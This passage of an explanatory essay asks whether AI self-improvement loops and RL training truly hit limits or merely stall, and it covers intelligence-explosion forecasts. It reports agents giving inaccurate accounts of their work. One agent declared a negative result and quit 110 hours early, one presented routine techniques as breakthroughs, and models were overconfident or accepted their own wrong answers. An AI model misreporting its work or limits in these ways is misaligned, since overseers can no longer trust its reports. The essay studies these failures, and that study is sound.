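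ProRL's long training greatly improved the model's first attempts, but at 128 attempts the model solved fewer of these problems than its base model did. The two larger models show no such loss, though it might appear with more attempts. In four GRPO runs by Yang, the trained models fell behind their base models only at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096.

The averages hide large changes in both directions on individual problems. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, one had 105 correct answers and the other had none. Results on hard problems improved on average, and the loss came from the 2% to 3% of problems solvable by the base model on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. When given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, the trained model solved fewer than half of these.

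Once every attempt at a problem fails, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing more from it. The model might still regain the ability to solve that problem through what it learns on others, but continuing the same loop would not directly restore it.

### New abilities or better odds

Some 2026 experiments do report gains that persist when the model gets many attempts at each question. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a small collection of texts. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 such questions and the base model solved 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the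 base model solved.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the expansion to the need for searches in sequence. But on questions that needed two independent searches, the agent also gained five and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, the combined result of ten gains and two losses would occur about one time in fifty. On mathematics problems, which the agent was not trained on, it gained three and lost three.

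*KARL* (2026) reports a search agent whose best score in two attempts beat its base model's best score in sixteen. This is weak evidence of a new ability, because sharpening could produce the same result. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 5% to 40%, the chance of at least one success is 64% in two attempts after training, compared with 56% in sixteen attempts before. A fairer test would give both models the same large number of attempts. KARL also began solving some questions that its base had failed every time, but a limited number of attempts can't establish that the base would never have solved them.

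The training objective can also matter. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a different objective solved every AIME 2025 problem that the base or the GRPO-trained model solved, and three more.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pre-trained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first imitated worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only sharpened it. The paper suggests that imitation had already supplied the solutions, so reinforcement learning could only refine them.

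Evidence from inside a model points towards sharpening. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined 13 stages in the training of OLMo-2-1B, a small language model. They trained simple classifiers to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, with no clear improvement. The model may still have changed in ways that these simple classifiers couldn't detect.

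The two accounts also differ less than they appear to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR makes new combinations of simple steps possible by improving the steps themselves. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. The whole solution succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will probably all fail. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the whole solution succeeds 35% of the time. The model can now solve a problem that it couldn't solve in practice before, even though training only improved steps it could already do.

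A little outside help can sometimes get a model past problems it always fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used 256 attempts per problem to find where each of five models began to fail. For each model, they chose ten problems it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten it never solved. A stronger model wrote structured solutions to these 20 problems, and the weaker model trained on those solutions before returning to GRPO. They ran this cycle three times.

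Training with a teacher raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The models could therefore learn more than ordinary RLVR had taught them. But the teacher supplied information that the loop didn't have, so the result doesn't show that the models could have made these gains on their own.

### Reading the training log

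When a training run levels off, the developer wants to tell from the log whether the learning signal has disappeared or no further gain is available. Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) lists symptoms from training runs on one or a few graphics processors. If the reward stays at zero, Verma advises checking whether rewards vary within groups and whether the program extracts and scores answers correctly. If the reward is above zero but the share of solved problems stays flat, the advice is to check whether the task is within the model's reach and whether rewards are too rare. The suggested remedy is distillation from a stronger model.

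These signs are useful for finding faults, but they can't show that no improvement is left. Suppose a model always solves 60 of its 100 training problems and always fails the other 40. The average reward is 0.6, but every group of attempts at a problem is either all correct or all wrong, so the model gets no training signal. The developer could detect this by counting the groups with mixed results.

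That count would still not show whether the model can ever solve the 40 problems. If it can solve each of them once in 100,000 attempts, then with 16 attempts per problem in each pass through the training set, the first success on any of them will take about 156 passes on average. Until then, the log will be identical to that of a model that can never solve them.

The presence of a training signal doesn't show that training is working either. In the ProRL runs that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, 41% of the attempts still came from groups with mixed results, which provide a signal, but the scores barely moved. Further gains were still possible, because training with 512 attempts per problem found them. A run can therefore stall without having lost its signal or exhausted the possible gains.

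Verma also gives examples of misleading measurements. In one run, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another case, a ranking based on 36 test questions changed when the test grew to 500. The chapter title "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand" is too strong as a general rule, given the experiments of Yang and of Zhai and colleagues. A developer would learn more by giving the model many more attempts at the unsolved problems, and then training a copy of it on a few worked solutions.

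### Networks that can no longer learn

A network can lose the ability to learn even from a good signal, a problem researchers call *loss of plasticity*. Shibhansh Dohare's group at the University of Alberta demonstrated it in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. In one experiment, a network learned a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. The tasks didn't become harder, but the network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the accuracy of a simple linear model.

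A new network of the same size would have learned the later tasks as well as the old network had learned the early ones. So better weights existed, but training could no longer reach them from the old network's current weights. Over time, many of the old network's units had stopped responding to any input, its weights had grown, and its internal features had become less varied. Continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values prevented the decline.

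This evidence comes from networks trained on a long succession of changing tasks, and large language models may behave differently. In 2025, Jacob Springer's group at Carnegie Mellon found a related problem in the language model OLMo-1B. After instruction tuning, a version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2% worse than one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. The group proposed that longer pre-training had made the weights more sensitive to any later change, which is a different fault from units that no longer respond.

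A developer can test for both faults by giving the same new training to an earlier copy of the model. If the earlier copy scores higher after this training, the later one had not reached the limit of its design. If both stall at the same score, the data, the reward or the training method may be the cause, or the score may be the design's limit.

### Fixed weights and a changing harness

A system can also keep its model's weights fixed and improve only the harness around the model. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that such a system must eventually level off because its quality score is limited to between 0 and 1. A system that starts at 0.4 can gain at most 0.6 in total, so it can make no more than 60 gains of 0.01.

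Two assumptions connect this arithmetic to the weights. The first is that rewriting the harness can let the agent make changes it couldn't make before. For example, an agent could write a script that isolates tests, then use it to check patches it previously couldn't check. The second is that the weights limit how well the system can perform with any harness the model can build. The system would then level off at or below that limit, and only a change to the weights or architecture could raise the limit.

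The conclusion depends on the second assumption. The arithmetic applies equally to a system that retrains its model, because any score with a maximum limits the total gain. Fixing the weights matters only if it caps the score below that maximum. That is doubtful if the harness can contain anything the model can write. A language model that plays chess badly could write a search program that plays far better, or train a second model and call on it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say that neither assumption is a theorem. They used Lean to check the algebra, but this can't test the assumptions.

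Their theorem also gives little information about any particular stall, because it requires the gains to shrink eventually but not steadily. A system could gain almost nothing for a hundred rounds and then gain 0.3 from a new tool without contradicting the theorem.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had a coding agent work on 55 real software issues for four rounds each, and the gain per round shrank towards zero. In 401 development sessions with AI tools, the amount of code changed also fell from one commit to the next. But the same decline appears in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so it isn't evidence of a ceiling set by a model's weights. The researchers propose a more direct experiment, not yet run, that would keep the model fixed, add capabilities to the harness one at a time, and measure how many tasks the agent can solve within many attempts.

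If a system runs several copies of an agent and picks the best answer, the result is only as good as the best copy's, so adding copies doesn't raise the limit. A majority vote can do better than any one copy, but only if the copies fail on different tasks. In one test of 30 agents, all using models from one company, there were 23 tasks out of 55 on which at least half of the agents failed.

### Training on the model's own output

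In January 2026 Hector Zenil argued that language models cannot keep improving by training on text they generate themselves. In his mathematical model, each generation learns from a mixture of outside data and the previous generation's output. As the share of outside data falls towards zero, the output becomes less varied, because any finite sample misses some rare possibilities, and errors accumulate, because nothing corrects them.

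To see how variety disappears, suppose each generation of a model produces 100 answers to a question and the next generation copies their frequencies exactly. A correct answer with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of being absent from the sample, and if it is absent, it never returns. On average, the chance that two answers differ shrinks by 1% per generation, so after 100 generations it is 37% of its original value. In Schaul's terms, coverage has failed, but the model has not reached the limit of what a network of its size could represent.

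The conclusion depends on outside data dwindling to almost nothing and on each generation imitating its sample without selection. Without selection, a rare correct answer is usually lost. But if a reliable checker discards every wrong answer, the correct answer only has to appear once in the 100, which happens 63% of the time, for the next generation to train on nothing else.

Zenil replies that reinforcement learning with an imperfect checker leads to a similar collapse. This is plausible where the model can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes, but it doesn't follow for a sound proof checker, which adds information that the model did not generate. Chen and colleagues observe that self-improvement has been strongest where the checks are most reliable, in a ranking that runs from formal verifiers down to a model's assessment of its own work.

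Even a sound checker can't preserve every correct answer, because it can reward only answers the model produces. On some problems, Yang's trained models settled on one wrong answer, even though a program could check the answers to all of these problems.

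## Whether the system's own judgement can be trusted

If a developer asks a stalled system whether it has reached its limit, the answer may be wrong, because the system may lack the ability to notice improvements it has overlooked. Agents sometimes volunteer such a judgement. One announced a practical limit of 1,710 clock cycles and later reached 1,644.

### The regress argument

The argument runs as follows:

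1. A system can stall below its limit because it lacks some ability, such as thinking of a certain kind of change or seeing the value of one.
2. Recognising that it has stalled below its limit can take the same ability.
3. A system with this defect will therefore report that it has reached its limit, just as a system at its limit would.
4. If the system checks its own report, the check may have the same defect, and so may a check on the check.

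*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes the same problem in software. An agent that misreads a specification may write code and tests that agree with each other and are both wrong. Even an agent that reads the specification correctly may test only the behaviour it had in mind.

The argument shows that the system's report may be weak evidence, not that it is false. Suppose the developer starts with even odds that the system has reached its limit, and a system at its limit reports this 95% of the time.

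| How often a system below its limit also reports a limit | Chance that the report is correct |
|---|---|
| 95% | 50% |
| 60% | 61% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 1% | 99% |

If the defect makes both systems equally likely to report a limit, the developer learns nothing from the report.

Some stalls leave the system's judgement intact. When a loop has run out of computing power, or its evaluator is too noisy, its proposer may still suggest good changes to try next.

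The weakest premise is that a system can recognise a missed improvement only if it is able to find it. A chess player who can't find the winning move may still know that stronger players win from that position. Similarly, the two-switch agent could report that it had never tested both switches together, without knowing whether the pair would score 75 or 55. A system can therefore have good evidence that its search was too narrow without knowing what it missed. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems use such evidence.

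### Agents that settled too early

In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) had an agent improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. A separate program monitored the agent and, at each decision point, sent a summary of the evidence to a language model acting as judge. The program could reopen a run that the agent had ended.

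In one run, the agent tried to stop at a version whose score differed from the starting model's by no more than noise, and the program made it continue. In another, the program sent the agent back to try new combinations, but the run still ended with the starting model. Srinivasan and Paragiri don't report that the extra work produced a better model in either run. The agent lacked good grounds for stopping, but it may not have missed any improvements.

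One paper argues that an agent's self-assessment shares the bias of the score it is trying to raise. In the paper's clearest example, two versions had overall scores of 0.6774 and 0.6767, a difference within the noise. The judge rejected the higher-scoring version, which had lowered the score for boreal forest by 0.086, compared with 0.004 for the other.

The judge ran on the same model as the agent, GPT-5.5, but it had not produced the candidates, and it received a summary of the evidence that included the regional results. If the example is typical, the agent's poor judgement comes partly from its situation rather than the model, and a copy of the model in a different situation can correct that part. But this is a single run, and Srinivasan and Paragiri leave open how often such a judge changes the outcome.

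An agent may also misjudge how widely it has searched. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 20 published scientific benchmarks, with 12 hours and eight graphics processors per run. At least one agent beat the published best result on every benchmark. But Claude Code repeatedly presented cosine learning-rate schedules, a long-standing way of reducing the size of training steps over time, as a creative breakthrough. An agent that mistakes routine techniques for creative ones will overestimate how much of the design space it has explored.

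Zhong and colleagues then added three sets of instructions. One told the agent to read the literature and put ambitious ideas first, and another helped it manage its experiments. The third interrupted it every hour with questions, such as whether it was designing creative experiments or "just tweaking hyperparameters". The average improvement over the published results rose from 10.4% to 20.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 4.4% to 8.1% for Codex.

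The original runs had therefore generally ended below what the same models could reach in the same time. The hourly questions may have helped the agents notice that their search had narrowed, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the other instructions. People also wrote the questions after studying how the agents had failed, so the agents didn't diagnose the problem entirely on their own.

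In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), one agent treated its own failures as proof that nothing better could exist. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The people who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

One question was how to detect that a model's input data no longer resembles the data it learned from. The agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper reporting the negative result instead of returning to exploration. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this inference "a huge leap" and gave the paper the lowest of six possible grades. The other agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled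 on a method after five. The authors rejected its paper too.

The grades show that the agent's argument was bad, but they don't show that a detector exists. The set-up may have encouraged the argument, because the agent had to submit a paper. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and two questions are a small sample.

The agent's own reviewing process, which saw only the finished paper, caught the error, noting that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". The self-reviews never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. They were milder than the human reviews, and because both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewer would recognise a good one. Still, the system received the relevant criticism and responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims.

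This failure doesn't fit the regress argument, because the system recognised the flaw but didn't act on it. Other agents also noted a stall in their logs and kept the same design. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) similarly reports that agents kept consulting a source after judging it useless, even when they could see a running count of those judgements. A developer should therefore read a stalled agent's criticisms of its own work, even if the agent ignored them.

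### Predicting one's own success

Several studies have measured how well models judge their own abilities by asking them to predict whether they will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), one agent wrote a solution to each of 100 difficult programming tasks, and another agent running on the same model estimated the chance that the solution was correct.

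| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | Discrimination before the work | Discrimination after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

*Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. All three models scored slightly higher before seeing the solution than after, but the differences are too small to be statistically reliable. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the model from how hard the task is.

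Doubt was not much more informative than confidence. When Kaddour and colleagues asked Claude during the work to estimate its chance of success, its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. The drop was similar in runs that succeeded and runs that failed.

*Blind Spots* (2026), a later study, found the same overconfidence in other models when they estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41.

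Overconfidence can make a system stop too early if it overrates its finished work, or continue too long if it overrates its next attempt. These studies also covered only whether an attempt would succeed, not whether a better version existed, so they don't measure how often a system is wrong when it reports that it has reached its limit.

### Learning from past mistakes about stopping

A developer could measure how reliable the system's judgement is by keeping a record of its reports. Suppose the system has reported a limit 20 times, and later searches found something better in 14 of those cases. At most six of the reports were correct, and the true number could be lower because the later searches could have missed improvements too.

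Problems with proven limits give a cleaner test. The developer could show the system some travelling-salesman routes that are provably the shortest and others that are not, and ask whether each can be improved. Suppose half the routes are optimal, and the system reports a limit for 90% of those and 40% of the others. When it reports a limit, it is then correct 69% of the time. This answers the regress argument because the developer relies on the count rather than the system's reasoning. However, the error rates may be different on problems whose limits nobody knows.

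Past results can correct a system's average confidence without helping it tell successes from failures. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT's estimates differed from its actual success rates by an average of 0.42. Asking it to look for bugs first reduced this to 0.30, and a standard statistical correction reduced it to 0.01. But this correction doesn't change which solutions get higher estimates, so discrimination between successes and failures stays at 0.58. Similarly, a system whose reports of a limit are right 30% of the time could learn to estimate a 30% chance that it has reached its limit at every stall, which would be accurate on average but wouldn't help in choosing which run to restart.

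*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models learn from their own failures. Each model could accept or decline nine programming contracts in a row, and could see all its earlier results. It earned $1 for each accepted contract it completed successfully and lost $1 for each one it failed. The chance of success was 50%, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

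Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its behaviour. Even the models that improved most became only slightly better at telling which contracts they could complete, so most of their extra profit came from accepting fewer. These are old models, but the experiment shows that a record of failures can make a system more cautious without making it much better at judging which tasks it can do.

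### Recognising a gain that someone else proposes

Systems can often recognise improvements that they would not have produced. For example, a model can run a training method it would never have proposed and check the score. A stalled system that can do this would mainly need a source of unfamiliar proposals.

This answers the regress argument for any proposal that the system receives and can test. But a system that reports reaching its limit is also making a claim about proposals that nobody has made. Confirming that nothing better exists can be much harder than checking an example, as with coNP and NP.

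Some evidence suggests that language models are worse at noticing missing content than errors. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models could detect flaws in written reasoning. They noticed 31% of missing premises with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed the types of flaw, with the same rate of false alarms. A checklist of kinds of change might similarly help a stalled system identify what it hasn't tried, but only if someone has already thought of the relevant kind.

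Models are also limited in how well they can recognise correct answers when no test is available. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites a study of business and finance questions in which models acting as judges agreed with human experts mainly on questions the judges could answer themselves. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even in a new conversation, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a model that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept 37% to 68% of its own.

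### Copies, other models and people

A developer might ask ten copies of the system whether it has reached its limit. Ten matching answers carry much less evidence than ten independent ones if the copies make the same mistakes. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.24 between different models. Two judges trained from the same model with different random seeds had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39.

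| Correlation between errors | Ten judges are worth | A hundred judges are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 100 |
| 0.24 (different models) | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.38 (same model, different training seeds) | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 (identical errors) | 1 | 1 |

Exact copies would probably have even more correlated errors than the two trained judges, because the copies share all their weights and differ only in the random sampling of their text.

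Using different models as judges helps less than their number suggests, because models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones, and that the panel did not clearly beat its best member. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With three wrong options, chance would give 33%. The more accurate models had more highly correlated errors, so this problem may grow as models improve.

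The three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested also often agreed on wrong predictions. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction about success on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models reviewed finished solutions for bugs, they agreed on fewer tasks (44%), but 38% of those shared predictions were correct.

Correlated errors matter less if the developer asks the judges for proposals instead of votes. One change that demonstrably raises the score outweighs a hundred reports that the system has reached its limit. Copies of a model can be useful for this despite their shared weights. *When Does a Second Model Help?* reports that reviews by the same model had only 52.2% of their findings in common, and new agents that started without the old conversation found improvements their predecessors had missed. But if every copy fails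 to find an improvement, the correlation matters again, because they may all have missed the same thing.

People can also make proposals, and a human instruction restarted some stalled training runs. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the development of a language model, includes a survey of 56 people who worked on the project. They recalled the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks. People helped to resolve 76% of these difficulties, and agents recovered from 23% on their own. The people who helped mostly supplied missing context, clarified requirements, diagnosed the problem or changed the method. They took over the work in only 0.7% of cases.

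These figures come from memory, and they don't show that the agents would have stayed stuck without help. People also share blind spots. Leech's five kissing-number records lasted 57 years, although none was optimal and mathematicians could examine them the whole time. So if a human reviewer agrees that a system has reached its limit, that adds evidence but doesn't prove it.

### Whether better systems diagnose themselves better

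The regress argument might also weaken as the system improves. A system that gets better at research may get better at noticing gaps in its work, so one version's blind spot could disappear in the next.

A stalled loop accepts no new versions, so the system must diagnose the stall with the abilities it already has. It may discard a version that is better only at diagnosis, because that version would not immediately score higher. An archive that keeps lower-scoring versions, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, would give such a version a chance to prove useful.

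More capable models also don't reliably know their own abilities better. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they could do, although the Claude models did improve. In the *Atria Dawn* project, later tasks needed diagnoses similar to ones people had already given, because what an agent learned from a failure stayed in that session or its records.

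Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose that self-improvement can sustain itself only above an *introspection threshold*. They define introspection as a system's capacity to simulate its own operations and use the results to choose changes. Introspection requires an adequate description of the part being improved. For a language model, that description would have to cover the weights, though not necessarily list every one.

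The idea comes from John von Neumann's work on machines that build other machines. He argued that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. His self-reproducing machine contains a blueprint of itself. It makes two copies of the blueprint, then builds a new machine from one copy and attaches the other to it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-improving AI has a similar threshold, with self-simulation in place of self-reproduction, and that present systems stall because they are below it.

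That suggestion is an analogy. Zhang and colleagues prove results about programs that can rewrite themselves completely, meaning that a series of changes could turn them into any program. They construct an introspective program with this ability and prove that any finite, self-contained program that can direct such rewriting must contain a description of its whole working part and an interpreter that can read the description.

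These theorems don't show that sustained improvement requires complete rewriting. An agent might improve for years by changing only its tools and training data. Evolution also produced increasingly complex organisms, though none of them simulated itself to choose mutations. Zhang and colleagues could reply that evolution relies on the environment to test organisms, whereas their conjecture concerns autonomous systems. But self-improvement loops usually rely on an outside evaluator too.

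Zhang and colleagues review current models and find only partial self-knowledge. In one study they cite, a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on examples of that behaviour. In another, models predicted their own grammatical judgements no better than similar models could. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't establish full introspection in current models. It also doesn't show that the lack of introspection causes stalls, since poor feedback or a narrow search could produce the same plateau.

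Crossing the threshold would not give a system a reliable way to recognise its limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement, even for introspective programs. A complete self-description also doesn't enable a system to judge changes to itself. For example, a program that prints its own source code contains such a description, but it can't determine whether a shorter program would print the same text.

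## What a stall would mean for forecasts of recursive self-improvement

Forecasters disagree about whether AI systems that do AI research would keep accelerating progress or soon run short of improvements. Their models often use a single number for how hard further progress is. That number changes in the same way whether good ideas have run out or the system is searching badly for those that remain, so a stall alone doesn't show which forecast to believe.

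### Recalcitrance, obstacles and returns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), wrote the speed of an AI's improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort, and *recalcitrance* is the effort each further gain takes. Suppose a system spends ten units of effort a month and gains one point. If all ten units were useful, its recalcitrance is 10. If nine repeated old ideas and only one was useful, its recalcitrance is 1. An observer who can measure only total effort would calculate 10 in both cases. If the gains stopped, the observer would calculate infinite recalcitrance, even if one new idea could restart the gains.

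The philosopher David Chalmers separated these causes in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), which lists three structural obstacles to an intelligence explosion. There may be little room above the present level of intelligence. There may be plenty of room, but systems at the present level may be unable to build anything better. Or each system may build a better one, but by ever smaller margins. Only a lack of room is a limit in the sense used here. A system too weak to build a better successor has stalled below the limit, and shrinking margins can occur near the limit or far below it.

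Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion relies on what he called the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system (Yampolskiy, 2017, *The Singularity May Be Near*). A stall would be evidence against the thesis at the level where progress stopped, but much weaker evidence that no better system exists.

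Recent forecasts use a number, *r*, that researchers can try to measure. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define *r* as the number of times AI software doubles each time the cumulative research effort spent on it doubles. "Software" means everything except the hardware, and it doubles when it improves enough to help research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

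Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Each doubling of software then doubles the research workforce, but the next doubling also takes more work. The time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/*r* − 1). If the first doubling takes a month, the next ones take this long:

| Doubling | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
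| Second | 41 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 30 days | 7.6 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 30 days | 4.8 days |

When *r* is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty and progress accelerates. At *r* = 3, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 82 days, so it must fail before then. When *r* is below 1, progress slows, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle. Even so, at *r* = 0.7 the software improves 32-fold in the first 300 days.

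Progress can fizzle without reaching a limit. If *r* stays at 0.7, the software keeps doubling forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At *r* = 0.1, if one doubling took a month, the next would take about 43 years. Anyone watching such a system would say that it had stalled, although nothing in the model prevents further improvement. Eth and Davidson expect *r* to reach zero only at the fundamental limit of what the hardware can support.

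Their estimates of *r* come from research done by people. The central estimate is 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. After allowing for other kinds of improvement, they guess that *r* for AI software is between about 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing. They put the probability of a software-only explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI has fully automated the research, hardware stays constant and people don't intervene.

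The image-recognition estimate measures effort by counting researchers. Counting AI systems as researchers could be more misleading, because thousands of copies of one model may repeat one another's ideas. The measured *r* would then fall towards zero even though better software could still be found.

### Two explanations of the same curve

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, represents a ceiling by subtracting a damping term from the rate of growth. The term starts small and grows with capability until it cancels further progress. He notes that the term could represent a system running out of room for improvement, or one hampered by its own size and complexity. Complexity could stop the system well before it reached any optimum.

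A simple example shows why the record can't separate the two. Suppose one system has a limit of 60 and closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each round:

gain = 0.1 × (60 − score)

Another system finds six points of improvement in each round, but loses a tenth of its score because new parts interfere with old ones:

gain = 6 − 0.1 × score

The same equation describes both systems, so they follow the same curve and level off at 60. No one could tell them apart using data from before the stall, however much they had.

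The two systems would respond differently to a design change. If engineers halved the losses from interference, the second system would immediately start gaining three points per round and rise towards 120. The first would gain nothing, because interference wasn't limiting it.

After a failed search, progress can resume even more abruptly. The two-switch agent would go from 60 to 75 in a single test if someone tried both switches together, and some stalled coding agents improved soon after they were restarted without their old conversations. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, suggests that AI may progress through a series of S-shaped curves, each flattening until researchers find a new approach and rapid progress resumes. Progress could then be faster than before the stall. If computing power had grown tenfold in the meantime, researchers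 could immediately try the new approach at ten times the scale.

Some models predict that capability would grow without bound by a fixed date. Ord's main result proves that this can happen only if the gains add up without limit and the *generation time*, which is how long it takes to go once around the feedback loop, shrinks so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit before that date. He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. If they have a minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite by any date.

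Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as machines replace people in the loop, then settle into a fast but steady exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter. Capability would approach a ceiling only later. A forecaster who saw the growth rate stop rising might also misread the slowdown, concluding that the limit was near when the system had only reached its minimum generation time.

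Generation times also vary between parts of AI development. Ord's examples range from seconds for a better harness to months for better pre-training and decades for a new way of making chips. He expects a fixed model that keeps redesigning its own harness to run out of gains quickly. That stall would be little evidence about the slower loops, which might not yet have completed one round.

How large a gain looks also depends on the scale used. If a system's reliability rises from 99% to 99.9%, its success rate increases by less than one percentage point, but the average number of tasks between failures rises from 100 to 1,000. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Developers face the same difficulty when they fit a limit to past gains.

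### Whether scarce computing power would halt progress

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that researchers need computers to test their ideas. Suppose a company's computers can run 100 experiments a day. Doubling its AI researchers from 1,000 to 2,000 would produce more ideas to test but no more experiments. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* raises this objection, and *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the entrepreneur Matthew Barnett as saying that "data and compute bottlenecks" stand in the way.

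Eth and Davidson reply that better software lets each experiment use less computing power. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run 200 experiments a day instead of 100. Whether progress speeds up or slows down then depends on how quickly the number of experiments needed for each doubling grows. If the next doubling needs three times as many experiments as the last, it will take one and a half times as long. If it needs only one and a half times as many, it will take three-quarters as long.

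AI researchers might also learn more from each experiment, or predict the results of large experiments from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But more capable systems may require larger experiments, which would cancel some of the savings. Past researchers also got new hardware every few years, and may have picked the easiest ideas at each new scale. With fixed hardware, there would be no new scales to supply easy ideas. Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of *r* for these reasons, and they consider the question open.

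Training time raises a similar problem. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. If each takes 90% as long, they would fit into 20 months. In practice the runs would stop getting shorter at some point, and Ord argues that this would end the most explosive phase early.

Economists have also modelled bottlenecks across the wider economy. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors. In the model, growth became infinite within six years. They report that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough, which is one of the things critics doubt.

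A shortage of computing power probably caused the stall if progress resumes when a new data centre opens and the method hasn't changed. If progress instead resumes on the old hardware after a change of method, computing power was not the cause.

### The distance to physical limits

Physics sets a ceiling on any intelligence explosion, but current systems seem to be very far below it. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates the remaining room in *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently software uses it.

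| Source of improvement | Estimated room for growth |
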